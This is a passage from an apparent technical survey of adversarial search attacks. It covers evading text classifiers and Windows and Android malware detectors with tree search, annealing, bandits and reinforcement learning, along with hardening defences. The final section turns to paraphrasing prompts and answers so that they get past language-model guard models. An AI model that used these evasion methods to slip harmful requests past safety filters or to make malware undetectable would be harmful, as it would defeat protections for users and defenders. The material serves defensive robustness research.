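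The success rates need adjusting because readers did not always confirm the original label of an altered review. Local search changed BERT's decision on 89.6% of the SST-2 reviews. If readers confirm the label for only 78% of those, the share with a valid evasion is about 70%. The readers also disagreed with the original label on 13% of the unaltered reviews, and correcting for that gives about 80%. With three readers and 100 texts from each search, neither figure is precise. But the uncertainty about whether altered reviews keep their meaning is far larger than the difference between the two searches, which was 0.2 points in success and one point in the readers' agreement.

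The 2020 benchmark set its thresholds at 0.9 because Morris, Lifland and colleagues had earlier found that high thresholds help preserve meaning. High thresholds also discard good substitutes, so the low success rates they produce don't show that a classifier is robust to every harmless change of wording. Testers face the same trade-off when they test guard models by paraphrasing whole prompts.

In one published example produced without such filters, HowNet substitutes changed "the acting is poor" in an IMDB review to "the acting is wrenching", and "a stupid film" to "a bookish snapshot". The review still calls the film a waste of time, so its negative label remains correct and BERT is wrong to classify it as positive. In a shorter review that mentioned only the acting, "wrenching" could be praise.

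## Windows malware: tree search and annealing over program edits

A tester can run altered malware to check that it still does its damage, whereas readers have to judge whether a reworded review keeps its meaning. The detectors in this section are static, meaning they examine a program's file without running it.

### From a feature vector back to a program

A static detector converts a file z into a vector φ(z) and classifies the vector. The vectors make up the feature space, and the real files make up the problem space. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) explain why an attacker can't simply find an evasive vector and build the matching program. The mapping φ usually has no inverse, since several programs can share a vector and many vectors belong to no program. Eykholt and colleagues pointed out that the attacker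 can't follow the gradient back to the file either.

Suppose a detector uses the number of imported functions and the size of the file, and its gradient points toward three more imports and a file two kilobytes smaller. Imports take up space, so to produce a file with those features the attacker would have to cut something else, which the program may need. Pierazzi and colleagues call the extra changes that come with an edit "side-effect features". A search of the edit graph edits the file before computing its feature vector, so the detector's score already includes the side effects.

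Some studies edit descriptions of files rather than the files themselves. Boutsikas, Eren and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Malware Classifiers via Monte Carlo Mutant Feature Discovery*, used a dataset that describes 1.1 million Windows files but doesn't include them. One of their twelve edits makes a single change to a file's record to mark the file as digitally signed. They assumed that the altered malware would still function and left testing this to future work.

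Pierazzi and colleagues list four requirements that any realistic attack has to spell out:

- The edits must be available, meaning that the attacker can make them automatically. In programs this often allows adding things but not removing them.
- The edits must preserve behaviour. No algorithm can decide in general whether two programs are equivalent, so in practice they count as equivalent if they pass the same chosen set of tests.
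- The result must look plausible to a person who inspects it.
- The evasion must survive preprocessing, such as a step that deletes unused code before the detector sees the file.

The first two requirements determine the edges of the edit graph, and the last two remove nodes from it. *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* (2026) writes the first two as a condition on the change δ, which must come from a discrete set S(x) and preserve the program's meaning. Attacks often meet only some of the requirements. Pierazzi and colleagues mention an early attack on Android apps that only added entries to an app's manifest, the file that declares its permissions and components. The app still worked, but a defender could undo the attack by looking for permissions the app never used.

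### Early searches

The first searches used the same genetic and hill-climbing methods as the attacks on text. *Phantomware* (2026) still uses GAMMA, a genetic attack by Demetrio and colleagues, running it on five real samples from each of 57 malware families to produce training data for detectors. Attacks that used greedy hill climbing mainly chose which Windows function calls to add, and many of them produced lists of calls instead of working programs. Later attacks learned which edit to try next. MAB-Malware treats this choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler divides plays between slot machines with unknown payouts. According to *Adversarial Malware Generation in Linux ELF Binaries via Semantic-Preserving Transformations* (2026), it also minimises the edits.

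### The four phases of Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search, best known from programs that play Go, applies the same bandit idea to sequences of choices. Ling, Wu and colleagues (2024) used it in MalGuise, an attack described in *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing*. They argue that genetic algorithms and learned policies are too inefficient for a space as large as that of program edits. MalGuise makes one kind of edit, which splits a block of code at a function call and adds instructions that have no effect. Each edit requires choosing the call (the edit site) and the instructions to add.

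The root of the tree is the original program, and each child adds one edit to its parent. The search repeats four phases:

1. Selection follows the most promising branch among the nodes already in the tree.
2. Expansion adds a new node by making an edit that the tree does not yet contain.
3. Simulation makes random further edits from the chosen node and queries the detector. The reward is 1 minus the detector's malware score.
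4. Backpropagation adds the reward and one visit to the totals of the chosen node and its ancestors.

Selection ranks each child by

(total reward / visits) + λ · √(2 ln(visits to the parent) / visits to the child).

The first term favours edits that have earned high rewards, and the second favours edits that the search has rarely tried. Suppose the parent has had 20 visits. Child A has had 15 with an average reward of 0.5, and child B has had 5 with an average of 0.4. With λ at 1, A scores 1.13 and B scores 1.49, so the search picks B despite its lower average reward. With λ at 0.1, A scores 0.56 and B scores 0.51, so the search picks A.

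In the original algorithm, expansion adds a child for every possible move. MalGuise can't do this, because it can edit the same call repeatedly and the supply of inert instructions is unlimited. Instead, at each iteration it either returns to the best existing child or adds a new one, with equal probability. With the default of 40 iterations per round, about 20 try new edits and 20 revisit old ones. At the end of the round, MalGuise keeps the child with the highest reward. If that program still doesn't evade the detector, it becomes the root for the next round, up to a limit of six rounds. The search takes at most 246 queries, 240 for simulations and 6 to check the programs it keeps.

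The search is shallower than its name suggests. In the published pseudocode, each round looks only two edits ahead, because selection goes down one level and the default simulation makes one more edit.

Boutsikas and colleagues keep their tree smaller by sorting the edits on each path and skipping any combination the search has already examined in another order.

### How much the tree search contributes

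Ling and colleagues tested MalGuise on 10,000 malware programs and three detectors. MalConv reads the raw bytes of the file. Magic analyses the control-flow graph, which shows how execution can pass from one block of code to another. MalGraph combines this graph with the function call graph, which shows the calls between functions. The researchers set each detector's threshold so that it flagged either 1% or 0.1% of harmless programs. Evasion is easier at the 0.1% setting, because a program needs a higher score to be flagged.

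MalGuise succeeded on more than 97% of programs against MalGraph and Magic at both thresholds, and nearly as often when given only labels. Against MalConv at the 1% threshold, it succeeded on only 34%. Ling and colleagues then restricted the inert instructions to the 25 kinds that had appeared most often in successful evasions of MalConv, and the success rate rose to 98%. The search algorithm stayed the same, so the improvement came from the change in allowed edits.

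Another experiment used only half of the edit at a time. Splitting blocks without adding instructions, or adding instructions without splitting blocks, succeeded on less than 5% of programs against MalGraph and Magic. The two changes work well only in combination, as in the three-edit example where greedy search failed. Here the search doesn't have to find the combination, because every edit includes both changes.

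MalGuise also hardly needs its six rounds, since it still succeeded on more than 97% of programs against all three detectors when limited to two edits. Ling and colleagues didn't test a simpler search with the same edits, so their results can't show what the tree search adds.

Boutsikas and colleagues compared tree search with random search, using a decision tree as a surrogate. Tree search found evasions for 52% of the malware records, and random search for less than 23%. But editing the signature flag alone was enough for 71% of tree search's successes, and about nine in ten needed only one edit, so trying each of the twelve edits once would have found most of them. Random search did badly because it made edits without checking the obvious ones first.

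Only 8.8% of the evasions found by tree search, and 5.3% of those found by random search, also evaded a neural network trained on other data. The implementation may also have made tree search less effective. In the published pseudocode, one failed simulation resets the score of every node above it to minus infinity, which erases earlier successes.

### Checking that the malware still works

To test whether MalGuise preserves behaviour, Ling and colleagues ran programs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that records every call to Windows. They measured the distance between the original program's sequence of calls and the altered program's as the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one into the other, divided by the length of the longer sequence. If two sequences of 100 calls differ by 10 replacements, the distance is 0.1.

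Malware can behave differently each time it runs, so Ling and colleagues ran every original twice and measured the distance between the two runs. An altered program passed if its distance from the original was below the 99.5th percentile of these distances. In a random tenth of the evasions, 91% to 94% passed. A rival attack that rewrites raw bytes preserved the original behaviour only 39% to 51% of the time.

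Against MalGraph at the 1% threshold, a success rate of 97% and a pass rate of 92% mean that about 90% of programs had an evasive version that still behaved as before. The true share could be lower because a single limit for all programs has to allow for the most erratic ones, so a program that normally behaves the same way every time could change noticeably and still pass.

### Commercial antivirus products

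MalGuise's success rates against five antivirus products ranged from 11% to 75% on 1,000 programs. *PhantomCall*, a September 2026 preprint that introduces another attack on Windows detectors, reports a narrower range for three commercial products. It scanned 5,029 programs from each attack, all of which had already evaded MalConv or MalGraph. Between 14% and 18% evaded each commercial product, and the two attacks' rates differed by no more than three percentage points on any of them. About 75% evaded a fourth product, which only looks for known byte patterns.

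The commercial products also examine features that neither attack changes, such as imported functions and text strings. A success rate of more than 90% against a single classifier is therefore weak evidence of how well an attack would work against a product that combines several methods. The two studies also used different products and malware from different years, so the ranges are not directly comparable.

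### Greedy search and annealing

*PhantomCall* adds inert functions that the program actually calls, which changes both the function call graph and the control-flow graph. The search has access to the detector's score. *PhantomCall* tests the attack on MalConv, MalGraph and SAFE+GNN, the last of which uses only the function call graph. The table gives success rates (%) on malware collected in 2025, at thresholds that flag 0.1% and 1% of harmless programs.

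| Attack and search | MalConv, 0.1% | MalConv, 1% | MalGraph, 0.1% | MalGraph, 1% | SAFE+GNN, 0.1% | SAFE+GNN, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalGuise, tree search | 100 | 97.1 | 91.1 | 82.2 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| New edit, greedy | 100 | 98.3 | 96.8 | 96.9 | 97.4 | 85.0 |
| New edit, annealing | 100 | 99.5 | 95.3 | 94.5 | 88.7 | 64.5 |

The best search for each column succeeded on 85% to 100% of programs. Even among programs that a detector had originally scored at 0.999 or higher, at least 81% evaded it after the edits.

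MalGuise fails against SAFE+GNN because its edit leaves the function call graph almost unchanged. When the researchers removed the added functions from their own edit, its success rate against this detector fell from 97.4% to 0.9% at the 0.1% threshold. The reduced edit is close to MalGuise's, so it also allows a rough comparison of annealing with tree search. Neither method was consistently better against MalGraph, where annealing succeeded on 88.6% and 84.1% of programs at the two thresholds and tree search on 91.1% and 82.2%.

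Greedy search does better than annealing in four of the six columns, ties in one and does worse in one. But annealing's evasions more often need only one edit site, by 10 to 18 percentage points against MalConv and MalGraph. *PhantomCall* attributes this to annealing's ability to accept worse candidates.

The published pseudocode doesn't support that explanation. Both searches pick an edit site at random, draw candidate edits for it, and keep the best one if it improves on the current program. When annealing accepts a worse candidate, it changes only a reference score. The next candidate still starts from the best program found at earlier sites, and the search still returns the best candidate found. With the same random draws and limits, the two searches would produce the same program at any temperature. This fits the paper's finding that varying the starting temperature from 0.3 to 1.2 changed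 the success rate by less than 0.6 percentage points.

The runs must differ in some other way, either in their settings or in how the code departs from the pseudocode. For SAFE+GNN, greedy search tried one candidate per site and annealing tried up to three, so greedy search could spend its time on more sites. Adding functions at many sites works against this detector, so the 20-point gap at the 1% threshold probably reflects how the two searches spent their time.

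Trying many candidates clearly helps. When the researchers drew only one random candidate per site, the success rate fell by 26 to 62 percentage points against MalConv and MalGraph. They didn't test a search that draws as many candidates but ignores the detector's scores until one succeeds, so part of the gain may come from having more chances rather than from using the scores.

The set of allowed edits matters at least as much. Limiting the inert instructions to a single type cut annealing's success rate against MalGraph from 96% to 5%.

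### When one edit is enough

Most evasions in *PhantomCall* needed only one edit site against MalGraph at both the 0.1% and 1% thresholds, and against MalConv at the 0.1% threshold. Against MalConv at the 1% threshold, the median was two sites, and only 23% of greedy search's evasions and 35% of annealing's needed one.

One edit is often enough here, so searching several edits ahead helps little. The difficulty is choosing the first edit from a very large number of options. The researchers also tried ranking the edit sites by their position in the program's graph, but no ranking was consistently better than choosing at random.

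These paths are short because a single edit can change so much. One edit in this graph can add several functions and a long run of instructions, while an edit in the text graphs replaces one word. If each inert instruction counted as an edit, the same evasion might take hundreds of edits. The number of edit sites is therefore a poor measure of a detector's robustness unless the comparison uses the same edit set. Against SAFE+GNN, the median was only two to four sites, but each site added about 3,000 functions, and at the 1% threshold the programs grew by a median of 16.5%.

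The researchers repeated the sandbox test on 1,706 evasions, and 86% to 97% kept their behaviour, depending on the detector and threshold. Against MalConv at the 1% threshold, 87% did, so the success rate falls from 99% to about 86% if only those evasions count. The most common failures against MalConv and MalGraph were programs that appear to read extra data from a fixed position in their own file, which the edit moves. The test left out originals that made fewer than 20 Windows calls, so it doesn't cover malware that does little in a sandbox.

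### Defences and their costs

Adversarial training reduced MalGuise's success rate to 55% against MalGraph, 83% against Magic and 51% against MalConv. Ling and colleagues retrained these detectors from scratch and report that the detectors' accuracy on unaltered files hardly changed. *PhantomCall* tests a lighter version, which fine-tunes each trained detector on 300 altered malware programs and 300 harmless programs.

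| Detector, 1% threshold | Success before fine-tuning | Success after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 99.9% | 81.0% |
| MalGraph | 97.1% | 82.7% |
| SAFE+GNN | 85.0% | 26.3% |

After fine-tuning, the remaining evasions of MalConv and MalGraph also needed two to three times as many edit sites, and the attack took three to four times as long to produce them. Deeper search could matter more against detectors fine-tuned this way, but nobody has compared search algorithms on them.

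The comparison includes only programs that both versions of a detector flag before any edits. For MalConv, this leaves 1,123 programs, compared with 3,662 in the main experiment. The table therefore doesn't show how much unaltered malware the fine-tuned detector misses.

Another defence is to remove the edits before classification, which tests the fourth requirement. Ling and colleagues ran a tool that deletes useless code and simplifies the control-flow graph. MalGuise's success rate fell by 17 percentage points against MalGraph, 5 against Magic and 23 against MalConv, but most of its evasions still worked. Fuzzy hashing, which looks for files similar to known malware, missed between half and three quarters of the altered programs at the 1% threshold, even with the originals in its database.

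A defender who knows the attack can also write rules for the traces it leaves. One rule in *PhantomCall* flags any program with executable code outside the standard code section of the file. It caught every altered program but flagged 9.5% of 6,867 harmless ones. Flagging programs that match any of three rules also caught every altered program, with 17.4% false positives. On a computer with 1,000 harmless programs, these two approaches would raise 95 and 174 false alarms, compared with about 10 for a detector set to a 1% false-positive rate.

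A narrower rule, which also checks how the added functions are connected, caught 99.9% with 0.1% false positives, but only 10.5% after a small change to the edit. The rule that catches everything also depends on how the attack builds its files. When Ling and colleagues tested a similar rule on MalGuise, which doesn't always add a new section, it caught only 70%.

False-positive rates of 9.5% or more are too high for blocking programs outright, but they could be acceptable for choosing which files to run in a sandbox. Ling and colleagues note that MalGuise doesn't affect detectors that watch a program run, because its edits leave the program's execution unchanged. Such detectors therefore have an advantage against attacks that must preserve behaviour, but running every file takes far more time and computing power than scanning it.

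## Android malware: separating the search strategy from the set of edits

The tests of MalGuise did not establish how much its tree search contributed. McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) address this question for Android apps in *REPLICANT*. They compare a new learned attack with several older strategies, giving them all largely the same edits, the same information and the same budget of 20 queries.

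The new attack, also called REPLICANT, uses reinforcement learning, which trains a program by trial and error to maximize a reward. Studies that use this method often don't show what the training achieved. McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 66 papers that apply it to security. In 15 of them, it was unclear whether the trained agent did any better than an untrained one with the same edits and set-up, and another 18 only partly tested this. The same confound affects the text studies, where a looser edit set could make a weak search look strong.

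The simplest way to check whether a search strategy helps is to compare it with choosing among the same edits at random. According to *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026), an early learned attack on Windows malware evaded its target only about two percentage points more often than random choice did. On one collection of malware, the trained agent's edits reduced the median number of commercial scanners that flagged a file from 54 to 26 out of 65, while random edits reduced it to 16.

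### Choosing between an edit and a query

REPLICANT treats an attack as a sequence of choices. At each step it either adds a piece of harmless code to the app or submits the app to the detector. A neural network takes the app's current feature vector as input. One part of the network chooses between these two actions, and another part picks the code to add. Each addition is an edge in the edit graph. The attack never removes anything, so an altered app's features depend on which pieces it contains, not on the order in which they were added.

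The network receives a reward of 100 for evading the detector and loses 1 for each addition and for each query in which the detector labels the app as malware. An attempt lasts at most 100 steps. Suppose an app needs six additions to pass. Submitting it after three additions and again after six gives a total of 100 − 6 − 1 = 93. Submitting it after every addition gives 100 − 6 − 5 = 89, and submitting it only once, after ten additions, gives 100 − 10 = 90. These totals ignore the slight discount that training applies to later rewards. The network therefore has to learn roughly how many additions an app needs. The rule it learns for choosing the next step is called a policy.

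The target returns only its label. REPLICANT learns its policy beforehand on a surrogate, also from labels alone, over 25,000 attempts. The 20 queries to the target don't include these attempts.

In the published design, the target's outputs determine only when the attack stops. The network's input doesn't include them, and during an attack it always takes the highest-scoring option, so the app determines the order of the additions. If the target classifies the app as malware, the attack continues with the next addition of code.

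### The comparison

The seven detectors are two linear models, a random forest and four neural networks. Each comes in three versions that compute different features, from 379 to 11,912 per app. The edit set varies from 1,739 to 4,804 pieces of code, because an attacker leaves out any piece that doesn't change any of the features in use.

For each of two training years, the researchers trained surrogates on one half of the data and targets on the other. That gives 7 × 3 × 2 = 42 surrogates and 42 targets, or 1,764 pairs. In 42 of the pairs, the surrogate matches the target in type, features and year. The researchers repeated the experiment with ten random seeds.

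The experiments used malware from the year after the target's training data, and only apps that every detector flagged before any edits. This excludes a lot of malware, because detectors trained on 2021 data missed 64% of the unaltered malware from 2022.

| Strategy | Success, matched pairs | Success, all pairs | Average queries, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| REPLICANT | 96.6% | 78.8% | 7.4 |
| Greedy selection | 77.7% | 65.2% | 9.3 |
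| Random additions, keeping improvements | 69.7% | 56.6% | 11.7 |
| Random choice | 62.6% | 59.4% | 10.4 |
| Tree search | 61.5% | 61.5% | 10.6 |

Greedy selection, from Pierazzi and colleagues, starts with the pieces that lower the surrogate's score most. Another strategy tries random pieces and removes any that don't lower the score. Tree search groups the pieces in a tree and favours branches that have lowered the score. Random choice picks the next piece at random and also decides at random when to query.

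Random choice evades the target for about three fifths of the apps, so anyone with these edits could achieve much of REPLICANT's success without its search strategy. The random baseline also depends heavily on the data. In a second version of the dataset, an app counts as malware only if at least four commercial scanners flag it, instead of two. Random choice then succeeds on 81.8% of apps across all pairs and REPLICANT on 94.1%, which narrows the gap from 19 points to 12. An attack with a success rate of 80% would therefore clearly beat random choice on the first version of the data but do slightly worse than random choice on the second.

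### Whether guided search is worthless

Across all pairs, tree search beats random choice by only two points, and keeping improvements does worse than random choice. The guided searches had several disadvantages unrelated to guidance, so these results don't show that guiding a search by scores is pointless.

The tree search and the strategy that keeps improvements were designed to use the target's scores, but here they had only the surrogate's scores. With matched surrogates, whose scores resembled the target's, the strategy that keeps improvements beat random choice by seven points. When the surrogates could differ from the target, their scores were a poor guide and the strategy did worse than random choice.

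Tree search also used a smaller edit set of 662 additions. In a preliminary test with one set of features, it succeeded on 51.8% of apps with these additions but only 34.7% with the full set, so the researchers kept the smaller set. REPLICANT succeeded on 76.6% of apps with the same 662 additions and 95.5% with the full set. In that test, REPLICANT with the full set led tree search with the smaller set by 44 points, of which 19 came from the larger edit set and 25 from the search strategy. Nobody ran random choice with only the 662 additions, so tree search and random choice were using different edit sets when they nearly tied.

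The query budget was also small for the tree search, which starts afresh on every app and had 20 queries to explore 662 options. MalGuise's tree search could use up to 246 queries. The 20-query search had the same success rate for matched pairs as for all pairs, which suggests that it made little use of even the best surrogates.

The budget also limits the number of queries but not the number of additions. Tree search submits the app after every addition, as does the strategy that keeps improvements, so neither can add more than 20 pieces. Random choice must add at least one piece after each failed query. If it then chooses between adding and submitting with equal probability, it adds two pieces per query on average, or about 40 in 20 queries. If extra harmless code generally makes an app look more harmless, the larger number of additions alone gives random choice an advantage. McFadden and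 colleagues report the average number of queries for each strategy but not the average number of additions.

Greedy selection does better than random choice overall, and the results for matched pairs show where guidance works.

| Target | REPLICANT | Greedy selection | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model (SVM) | 99.1% | 99.1% | 74.2% |
| Linear model with capped weights (SecSVM) | 98.2% | 98.7% | 54.3% |
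| Random forest | 93.3% | 65.8% | 70.7% |
| Neural network (DeepDrebin) | 96.5% | 94.5% | 57.9% |
| Neural network (RAMDA) | 99.9% | 64.5% | 82.6% |
| Neural network (HCC) | 98.7% | 96.1% | 81.6% |
| Neural network trained by reinforcement learning (DRMD) | 90.2% | 25.2% | 16.8% |

Greedy selection does as well as the learned policy on both linear models, as hill climbing's results on the linear bot detector would suggest. It also beats random choice by 37 points on DeepDrebin, but loses to it on the random forest and RAMDA. The learned policy's lead is largest on DRMD.

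In a later experiment, the researchers gave both greedy selection and the learned attack the target detector's own scores. Greedy selection succeeded more often against six of the seven detectors. It had an advantage because the detectors had been trained to resist the learned attack, but the result still shows that greedy selection has some value.

The comparison does support the narrower conclusion that an attacker with 20 queries and no scores from the target does better with a policy trained in advance on many apps than with a search that starts from scratch on each app.

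### How much a bandit can learn

Some of this advantage comes from knowing which additions generally work, which a much simpler method can learn. *MAB-Malware* (2020), the bandit attack on Windows malware, ignores the order of edits. It argues that tracking order makes the search space exponentially large, too large to explore within 60 trials.

In the version adapted for Android, the bandit keeps two counts for each addition, both starting at 1. After an evasion, it removes the additions one at a time to see which were necessary. It raises the first count for those that were and the second for those that weren't. To choose the next addition, it draws a random number for each from a beta distribution with its two counts as parameters, and picks the addition with the highest number. An addition with counts of 9 and 3 gets 0.75 on average. An untested one is equally likely to get any number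 between 0 and 1, so it beats the first one time in four. The bandit therefore mostly uses proven additions but keeps trying new ones.

The bandit uses the same preferences for every app, yet it succeeds on 71.2% of apps across all pairs. That is 12 points more than random choice, while REPLICANT's lead over random choice is 19 points. Preferences that don't depend on the app may therefore account for about three fifths of REPLICANT's lead. The rest would come from fitting the additions to the app and timing queries better, though the two attacks also differ in other ways.

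McFadden and colleagues adapted four other learned attacks from work on Windows malware. One succeeded on 73.2% of apps, and the other three on 56.6% to 59.7%, about the same as random choice. They credit REPLICANT's design on the basis of these results, but the amount of training also differed. REPLICANT trained for 25,000 attempts, the three weak attacks for 1,000 each, and the best of the four for only 6,144 individual steps. The gaps could be smaller with equal training.

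### Transfer from the surrogate

REPLICANT's success rate falls as the surrogate becomes less like the target. A different training year doesn't change the rate, but a different type of detector lowers it from 96.6% to 87.4%, different features lower it to 78.8%, and all three changes together lower it to 73.0%. Features matter so much because some of the additions may not change any of the target's features. A policy trained on RAMDA's 379 features also never learns about additions that affect only the thousands of other features in a larger set.

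McFadden and colleagues also took the apps that had evaded the surrogate and submitted them unchanged to the target. Of these, 43.3% evaded it, compared with 78.8% when the policy attacked the target directly. They conclude that the policy's learned ability to evade transfers better than the evasive apps themselves.

However, each finished evasion was submitted only once, while the policy got up to 20 queries. On average, the policy needed about three to overtake the finished evasions. Since the target's answers don't change the order of the additions, the policy may succeed largely because it keeps adding code after the app evades the surrogate. Extra changes also helped the bot accounts pass other detectors. A fairer test would give the finished evasions the same 20 queries and keep adding random or greedily chosen pieces to them.

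### Whether the altered apps would work

The researchers worked out in advance how each piece of code changes an app's features, then ran the attacks on feature vectors. The reported success rates therefore assume that the altered apps can be built and behave as before, two of the requirements for realistic program edits.

Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026), in *DroidBreaker*, dispute this assumption for edits that copy code from harmless apps. They report that these edits often produce apps that can't be built or don't work properly. Earlier studies missed many of these failures because they mostly checked only that the app could be installed and started. Scano and colleagues conclude that the published success rates are too high.

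The comparison between strategies is more reliable than the absolute success rates, since all the strategies copy code in the same way. But failures become more likely as an attack adds more code, so a strategy that makes many additions per query could lose more of its successes than one that makes few.

### Training detectors on the evasions

McFadden and colleagues next used the attacks for adversarial training. In each of 15 rounds, they trained the detector on new evasions of its current version. REPLICANT trained a new policy every round. The attacks had access to the detector's scores, because defenders who test their own detector have them. The table gives the average success rates against the seven hardened detectors.

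| Evasions used in training | Success of the learned attack | Success of greedy selection |
|---|---|---|
| From the learned attack | 9.9% | 16.3% |
| From greedy selection | 62.4% | 35.6% |

Training on the learned attack protects better against both attacks than training on greedy evasions. But the average evasion rate of 16.3% includes one detector, HCC, that greedy selection still evaded 51.2% of the time. Training on greedy evasions did not protect the ordinary linear model, and both attacks succeeded against it about 100% of the time.

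McFadden and colleagues attribute the difference to the variety of evasions each method finds. Greedy selection always makes the same choices for a given app and detector, so its evasions cover few paths through the edit graph. A policy in training tries many paths, and the researchers kept every distinct evasion it found. In one setting, the first round yielded about 16,000 evasions and the last only 221, even though the researchers had doubled the length of training twice by then.

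They don't say how many evasions greedy selection contributed, so their number may explain part of the difference. The hardening experiment has no baseline trained on random additions, which would have helped to settle this. Such a baseline could have been strong, as random alterations were in Ivgi and Berant's experiment with film reviews.

Hardening also made the detectors worse at ordinary malware detection. The researchers measured this with the F1 score, which combines the share of malware that a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. In the first month of testing, the average F1 score was 80.4 without hardening, 77.3 after training on greedy evasions and 74.8 after training on the learned attack, and one of the linear models lost 18 points.

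### New edits and monthly updates

The protection depends on which edits the attacker can use. The researchers hardened detectors with only half of the edits. Against detectors trained on the learned attack's evasions, that attack succeeded on 8.7% of apps when limited to the same half and on 91.3% with the full set. Against detectors trained on evasions from the weaker greedy attack, its success rate rose from 49.5% to 96.1%. The full set therefore reduced the advantage of training on the stronger attack from 41 percentage points to 5.

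Malware also changes over time, so a detector gets worse at recognising new malware unless someone updates it, and the updates can undo the hardening. The researchers simulated a defender who each month labels the 400 apps that the detector classifies with the least confidence and retrains the detector on them. The table gives averages over three years. The attack is a policy trained with access to the detector's scores.

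| Detector | F1 score | Success of the learned attack |
|---|---|---|
| Not hardened, no updates | 26.7 | 99.9% |
| Not hardened, monthly updates | 49.8 | 98.2% |
| Hardened, no updates | 29.5 | 0.1% |
| Hardened, monthly updates | 47.9 | 19.4% |
| Hardened, monthly updates with new evasions | 49.0 | 0.6% |

The hardened detectors stayed robust to this attack as the malware changed, but their F1 score fell below 30, too low to be of much use. Monthly updates raised the F1 score again but let the attack succeed on 19.4% of apps. Adding a round of new evasions to each update prevented nearly all of this loss of robustness.

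However, the attack in this test keeps using a policy from the detector's original training period. That policy succeeded on 0.1% of apps against hardened detectors without updates, whereas policies trained against such detectors succeeded on 9.9% in the previous experiment. The 0.6% in the last row is therefore probably much too low for an attacker who also retrains. The review of reinforcement learning in security lists assuming a fixed opponent among the common flaws of such studies.

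### Retraining both sides in turn

Other work from 2026 suggests that detectors should train against an attacker that keeps adapting. Outside malware, *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that language models trained alongside a learning attacker became more robust than models trained against a frozen attacker. *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* tests the idea on three families of Windows malware. A bandit algorithm attacks a random forest, the forest retrains on all the evasions found so far, and the cycle repeats until the bandit finds almost no new evasions.

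For the DCRat family, one round of retraining reduced the evasion rate only from 96% to 90%, while the repeated cycle reduced it to zero. For the other two families, the rates were 6% and 45% after one round, and 0% and 1.9% after the repeated cycle.

These results come from very small tests. The percentages are consistent with test sets of about 50 malware files per family, and even if none of 50 files evades detection, the true evasion rate could still be as high as about 6%. The paper also reports that the remaining evasions took 100 times as many queries as before, but an evasion rate of 1.9% in a test set this size means that only one file evaded detection.

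Training and testing also used the same bandit with the same edits. For DCRat, the bandit found 155 evasions in each of three rounds and then none. This sudden drop could mean that the forest had learned to recognise a trace common to all the altered files, which another attack might not leave. McFadden and colleagues' hardened detectors lost most of their protection when the attacker gained new edits.

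In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) tested hardened detectors against a different attack from the one used to harden them. Their Windows detector turns each file into an image and adapts to new malware every month. Without hardening, MalGuise succeeded on 13% of files, far less often than against the detectors in its own paper. Training on recent malware that MalGuise had altered to evade detection lowered this to 5%, but a gradient attack on the images still succeeded every time. Training against the gradient attack gave no consistent protection against MalGuise. This second result matters more in practice, because an image altered by the gradient attack may not correspond to any working program.

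Li and colleagues also added evasions made from older malware to the training data. MalGuise's success rate fell further, to 3%, but the detector's detection rate on unaltered malware dropped by 32% to 44%, and each monthly update took 77 times as long as without hardening. They recommend against including the older evasions, because training on recent ones alone gave most of the protection with hardly any loss of detection.

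## Safety filters for language models: edits that keep the meaning

Many companies that offer a language model also run a guard model, a classifier that scores the user's prompt or the model's answer for harm. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system blocks the exchange. Most guard models are language models retrained to classify text instead of answering it. Users can reword a request in any way that still asks for the same thing, so the edit set is far larger than the synonym lists used against sentiment classifiers.

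### Two goals on one graph

The nodes of this edit graph are versions of a prompt, and the edges are rewordings. A tester can start from a harmful request that the guard blocks and search for a version of the same request that passes. The tester can also start from a harmless request that passes and search for a version that the guard blocks.

A guard's evasion rate means little without the rate at which it blocks harmless requests, and vice versa, because a guard can get a perfect result on either one by blocking everything or passing everything.

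The goals also call for different tests. An adversary will pick the best rewording available, so the worst case that a search finds is the relevant one. Ordinary users run into wrongful blocks by accident, so for them the share of everyday requests that the guard blocks matters more than the worst case.

### Why meaning is a hard constraint

The size of an edit is a poor guide to whether it preserves the meaning. *Small Edits, Big Consequences* (2025), a test of six language models on programming tasks, reports that reversing one condition or swapping one unit can change the task. But when the researchers deleted 90% of the prompt, about 85% of the generated programs still passed the original tests. They take this as a sign that the models fall back on memorised solutions.

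Small changes in meaning can also add up. In the sequence "firm", "stern", "harsh", "cruel", each word is close in meaning to the one before it, but "cruel" means something quite different from "firm". A search that compares each candidate only with its parent can lose the original meaning through a series of such edits, so it should compare every candidate with the original.

That comparison requires another classifier, which also makes mistakes. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, used a small language model to decide whether two sentences mean the same, and tested it on 1,379 pairs that people had rated for similarity from 0 to 5. If a rating of 4 or more counts as equivalent, 64% of the pairs the model accepted were equivalent. It accepted 57% of all the equivalent pairs and about 10% of the others.

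An error rate of 10% is more serious in a search than in a single comparison. If a search proposes ten rewordings that all change the meaning, and the errors are independent, the model will accept at least one about two thirds of the time. When Pinneri and Louizos accepted only verdicts with at least 98% confidence, precision rose to 92%, but the model recognised only 6.5% of the equivalent pairs, so a search with that threshold would lose most of its graph.

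Measuring edits by meaning also rules out the A* search that gave exact answers for the bot detector. That search needs an admissible heuristic, which came from a limit on how much the detector's score can change per unit of cost. If the cost of an edit is how much it changes the meaning, two sentences with the same meaning are a distance of zero apart, yet a guard can put them on opposite sides of its threshold. In Pinneri and Louizos's example, one polite refusal gets a safety score of 0.98 and another gets 0.41. Such a guard has no limit on the score change per unit of meaning, so the only safe estimate of the remaining cost is zero, which turns A* into uniform-cost search. Nobody has found an admissible heuristic that does better. A tester can count changed words instead, but that doesn't measure how much the meaning changed.

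### Rewording the model's answers

Pinneri and Louizos measured how often paraphrasing a language model's answers, rather than users' prompts, changes a guard model's verdict. A language model with 4 billion parameters wrote several paraphrases of each answer, then discarded those it classified as different in meaning. Pinneri and Louizos scored the rest with six open guard models, which return the probability that an answer is safe and use a threshold of 0.5.

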